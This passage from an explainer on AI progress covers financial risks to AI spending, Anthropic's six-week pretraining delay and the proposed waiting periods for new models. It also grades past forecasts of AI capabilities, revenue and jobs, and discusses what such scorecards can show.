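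The Bank puts the cloud companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Besides existing debt such as bonds, this includes leases, promised purchases, guarantees and backup credit. Such contracts would make the losses larger, but they also make spending slower to fall, because a company that has signed a ten-year lease has to pay even after its managers change their minds.

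The Bank is also worried about financing that is complex, circular and hard to trace, as 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) reports. In a circular deal, a chip maker might invest in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both a customer and its investment. The Bank thought share prices still looked high by some measures even after the autumn's falls, and that they depended heavily on AI earning the profits investors expect.

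A loss of investor confidence would affect research in stages. Within weeks, companies would raise less money from each share they sold and pay more interest on new debt. Within months, AI companies that run at a loss would have to hire fewer people, limit free services or run fewer experiments. Builders would also cancel data centers they had not started. But many half-finished data centers would still open, so the industry's total compute could keep growing quickly for another year or two.

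If an AI company ran short of money, its customers might not notice at first. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small share of research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A company could therefore cut spending on experiments and still finish its next model on schedule. Later models would improve less, because the company would have fewer new ideas to put into them.

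The effect would vary between companies. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would cover more than three years of compute at its latest quarterly rate, though it would not cover the company's future commitments. OpenAI, which lost $13.5 billion on its operations in one quarter, would have to cut back much sooner. Companies with cash could benefit, because the price of renting chips would fall if other users gave them up.

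If total spending stopped growing, better chips would still multiply compute by about 1.5 each year. A collapse in spending like the one in the 1980s is less likely now, because AI companies have large revenues from customers, which their predecessors lacked.

### Slowing down on purpose

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

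In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of its length. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the run should start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

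Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. During such a period, a company is not allowed to use its new model to develop stronger ones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days for each model, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days for each model, which Amodei proposes as law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

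These medians are based on the assumption that companies keep to the waiting period until both milestones are reached, and Lifland is highly uncertain about them. They also come from a model in which advances in AI speed up further AI research. If that effect is as weak as Naam believes, keeping new models out of research would matter less, while a pause in pretraining could matter more.

Anthropic could slow down further because it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, according to a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). But one company's restraint has little effect on the frontier if its rivals continue. Progress would level off only with a slowdown on the scale that Lifland describes. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate,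 and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei opposes a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

### Which limit could come first?

The dates below assume that compute keeps growing at about its current pace until it meets the limit.

| Limit | When it could bind | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning has caught up with pretraining | Perhaps already | A return towards the slower pace of 2023 |
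| Cost of running models | Already, for some uses | New abilities take a year or two longer to spread |
| Loss of funding | Within months at companies that lose money; in one to two years for total compute | Compute grows about 1.5-fold a year if spending stays level |
| Leading developers' share of chips | 2027 or 2028 | Their compute grows about 2.5-fold a year |
| Public text | About 2028 | More expensive data or larger models |
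| Electricity | About 2029 | A cap on the largest training runs |

The timing of a deliberate slowdown depends on what companies and governments decide. A deliberate slowdown and a loss of funding are the limits most able to slow research sharply before the end of 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers. Shortages of text and electricity would probably come too late to prevent that, but they could limit how far such systems improve afterwards.

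## Which predictions have come true so far?

People who disagree about what drives AI progress have made different forecasts, and some of these can now be checked. They are a useful test because nobody can change them to fit the result. The oldest discussed here date from around 2016, when many businesses were just discovering deep learning.

### Three forecasts from around 2016

Andrew Ng, who then led 1,300 people working on AI at Baidu, did not expect another AI winter. According to *WSJ CIO Dinner on AI* (2017), a blogger's notes on one of his talks, he said that many industries go through "winter, winter, winter, and then an eternal spring". He argued that companies already earned money from supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples, so funders would not lose patience as they had in the 1980s.

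So far Ng has been right about the funding. Lynch (2017) cites a forecast that AI would help drive worldwide revenues from $8 billion in 2016 to more than $47 billion by 2020. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about two and a half times that much revenue. Ng's reason holds up less well, because companies spent heavily on language models before late 2022 despite earning little from them. Some of that money came from search and advertising, which had used supervised learning for years, so commercial value helped indirectly. "Eternal" also has no end date, and there has not yet been a crash to test whether customers' payments would keep research going.

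In a 2016 post on Overcoming Bias, *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that most of the value of prediction came from small problems, where firms would do better with simple statistics and clean data. Deep learning needed plenty of data and skilled staff, so he expected it to pay off in only a few big applications. He concluded that it could not "remake the world economy in two decades", and that the boom "must soon bust" to the extent that it relied on such hopes.

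The AI boom did not bust soon. Hanson had also listed signs that would suggest he was wrong, including huge new revenue streams and much higher share prices, and both have since appeared. His pipe comparison was reasonable for the networks of 2016, but a small business can now use a pretrained language model without its own data or specialists.

Robin Hanson's forecast about the world economy runs until 2036 and has held up so far. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue is about 0.1% of world output. Hanson wrote that even if self-driving cars replaced most drivers within a few decades, this would be within the historical range for automation. To clearly exceed that range, ten more jobs of that size would have to be automated in the same period, and nothing close to that has happened. He also thinks human-level AI is at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with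 Robin Hanson*. He thinks innovation mostly comes in many small steps and that this boom looks like earlier ones.

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council judged that broadly human-level machines were very unlikely within 20 years, a prediction that cannot be confirmed until October 2036. The council also expected machines to match or beat people at more and more tasks, which has clearly happened. It cited an analysis suggesting that automation would do the most harm to low-wage jobs. That prediction is hard to assess because AI has had little measurable effect on total employment, but businesses have adopted AI fastest in office work, much of which is well paid.

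Experts have become less confident in the 20-year judgment, but most probably still think it will hold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from scientists, economists and others. The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Together these imply a chance of about 20% by 2039, and somewhat less by 2036. The AI Futures Project is far more confident that the council will turn out wrong.

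### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

More recent forecasts are easier to score because they have exact numbers and early deadlines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with the expectations of AI experts, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). He also scored his own forecasts, including some he made as a member of LEAP.

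| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
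| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. His own forecasts for the two benchmarks were far too low, although both were higher than most. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, even the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters only expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

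The spring LEAP survey shows how quickly forecasts can go out of date. When it opened on 20 April, the longest task that AI could complete with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

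In the same survey, the median expert gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings. Even at the pace before late 2024, one doubling every eight months, AI would get there around the end of 2027, so the experts expected progress to slow well below that pace.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take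 several years. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem.

Some optimists came much closer than the median researcher, who was off by about 28 years. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, includes a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI reasoning model solving a Millennium problem in 2025. That was off by less than a year. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

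Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that, at low scores, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 41% during 2025. On the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), an equal gain in 2026 would have brought it to 96%. But OpenAI had announced a score of 24% for o3 in December 2024. Measured from that score, the gain in 2025 was smaller, and repeating it in 2026 would have brought the best score to only 60%. Both figures are far above Todd's forecast of 32%, but he made it in the summer of 2025, before the year's results were in.

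### Forecasters who were right, or expected too much

A group that followed AI closely predicted benchmark results much better. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored their forecasts.

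| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
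| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were nearly exact on FrontierMath and RE-Bench and too optimistic on SWE-bench. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore too strong for 2025. They overestimated public concern about technology roughly threefold, and their largest underestimate was of revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many of them also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

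*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast that overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that its measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes they had expected to take a year took about 18 months. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. When they weighted every prediction equally instead of averaging within categories first, the pace for 2025 came to 75% or 84%.

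OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Progress on SWE-bench was further behind, with a best score of 74.5% in mid-2025 against a forecast of 85%. AI's contribution to research was also behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo decided they had overestimated it at the start.

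Todd's revenue forecast may also have been too high. He predicted $225 billion for the frontier companies by the end of 2026, almost twice what OpenAI and Anthropic had in the autumn. In the spring, he used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that Mythos would complete six-hour tasks with 80% success, but METR then measured about half that task length.

Public figures have often greatly overestimated AI's effect on jobs and its everyday use. *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and nine of the other ten overestimated AI progress. Those nine included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and a claim that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. The review warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect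 the most.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit among five settled forecasts, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Its misses include Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and they remained in short supply. Hospitals therefore still needed radiologists, but these figures don't measure whether a neural network could read a scan better, which was the technical half of Hinton's prediction.

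Forecasters who expected slow economic change have done better. Todd and most others predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The interviewee in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with cities and regulations one at a time. But the slow-adoption view has also been partly wrong, since revenue and the use of AI at work both grew faster than most forecasters expected.

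### How much can a scorecard prove?

The questions are less independent than they look. One strong new model can beat the forecasts on mathematics, programming and computer use in the same week. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is about as informative as this many independent questions:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.7 between benchmarks, five of them provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent questions, and fifty provide only as much as 1.4. Questions about hospitals, wages or productivity would add more evidence, but there are fewer of them and they take longer to settle.

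Some forecasts are also hard to grade. A researcher predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. On METR's scale, models met this at a 50% success rate but not at 80%. Forecasts of the share of work done with AI's help are hard to grade because the starting level is uncertain. Tetlock and Karger describe the 18% that experts expect by 2030 as roughly four times the current level, which implies a current level of about 4.5%, but an earlier statement quoted in *2025 in AI predictions* put it at 2%.

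A good short-term record doesn't tell us whose long-term views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI achieved on four mathematics and language tests, while experts had given 24.6%. But accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later.

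Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in some other technologies, which is evidence that they don't simply underestimate technology in general. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. So AI did unusually well compared with expectations, but these results don't explain why.

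A correct forecast of the pace of progress is weak evidence about its cause, because several causes can produce the same pace. When Mythos scored above Anthropic's old trend, Todd listed four explanations that fitted the result: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that help with all long tasks, and more productive researchers. He thought chance or extra compute most likely, but METR's later work at Anthropic gave more weight to researcher productivity.

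Forecasters can predict progress well without knowing what causes it. In the 2022 tournament, a simple algorithm that extended past trends beat the typical individual, expert or superforecaster. To learn about causes, forecasters would have to choose questions for which the rival explanations imply different answers, such as how fast models improve at a company whose training compute has stopped growing.
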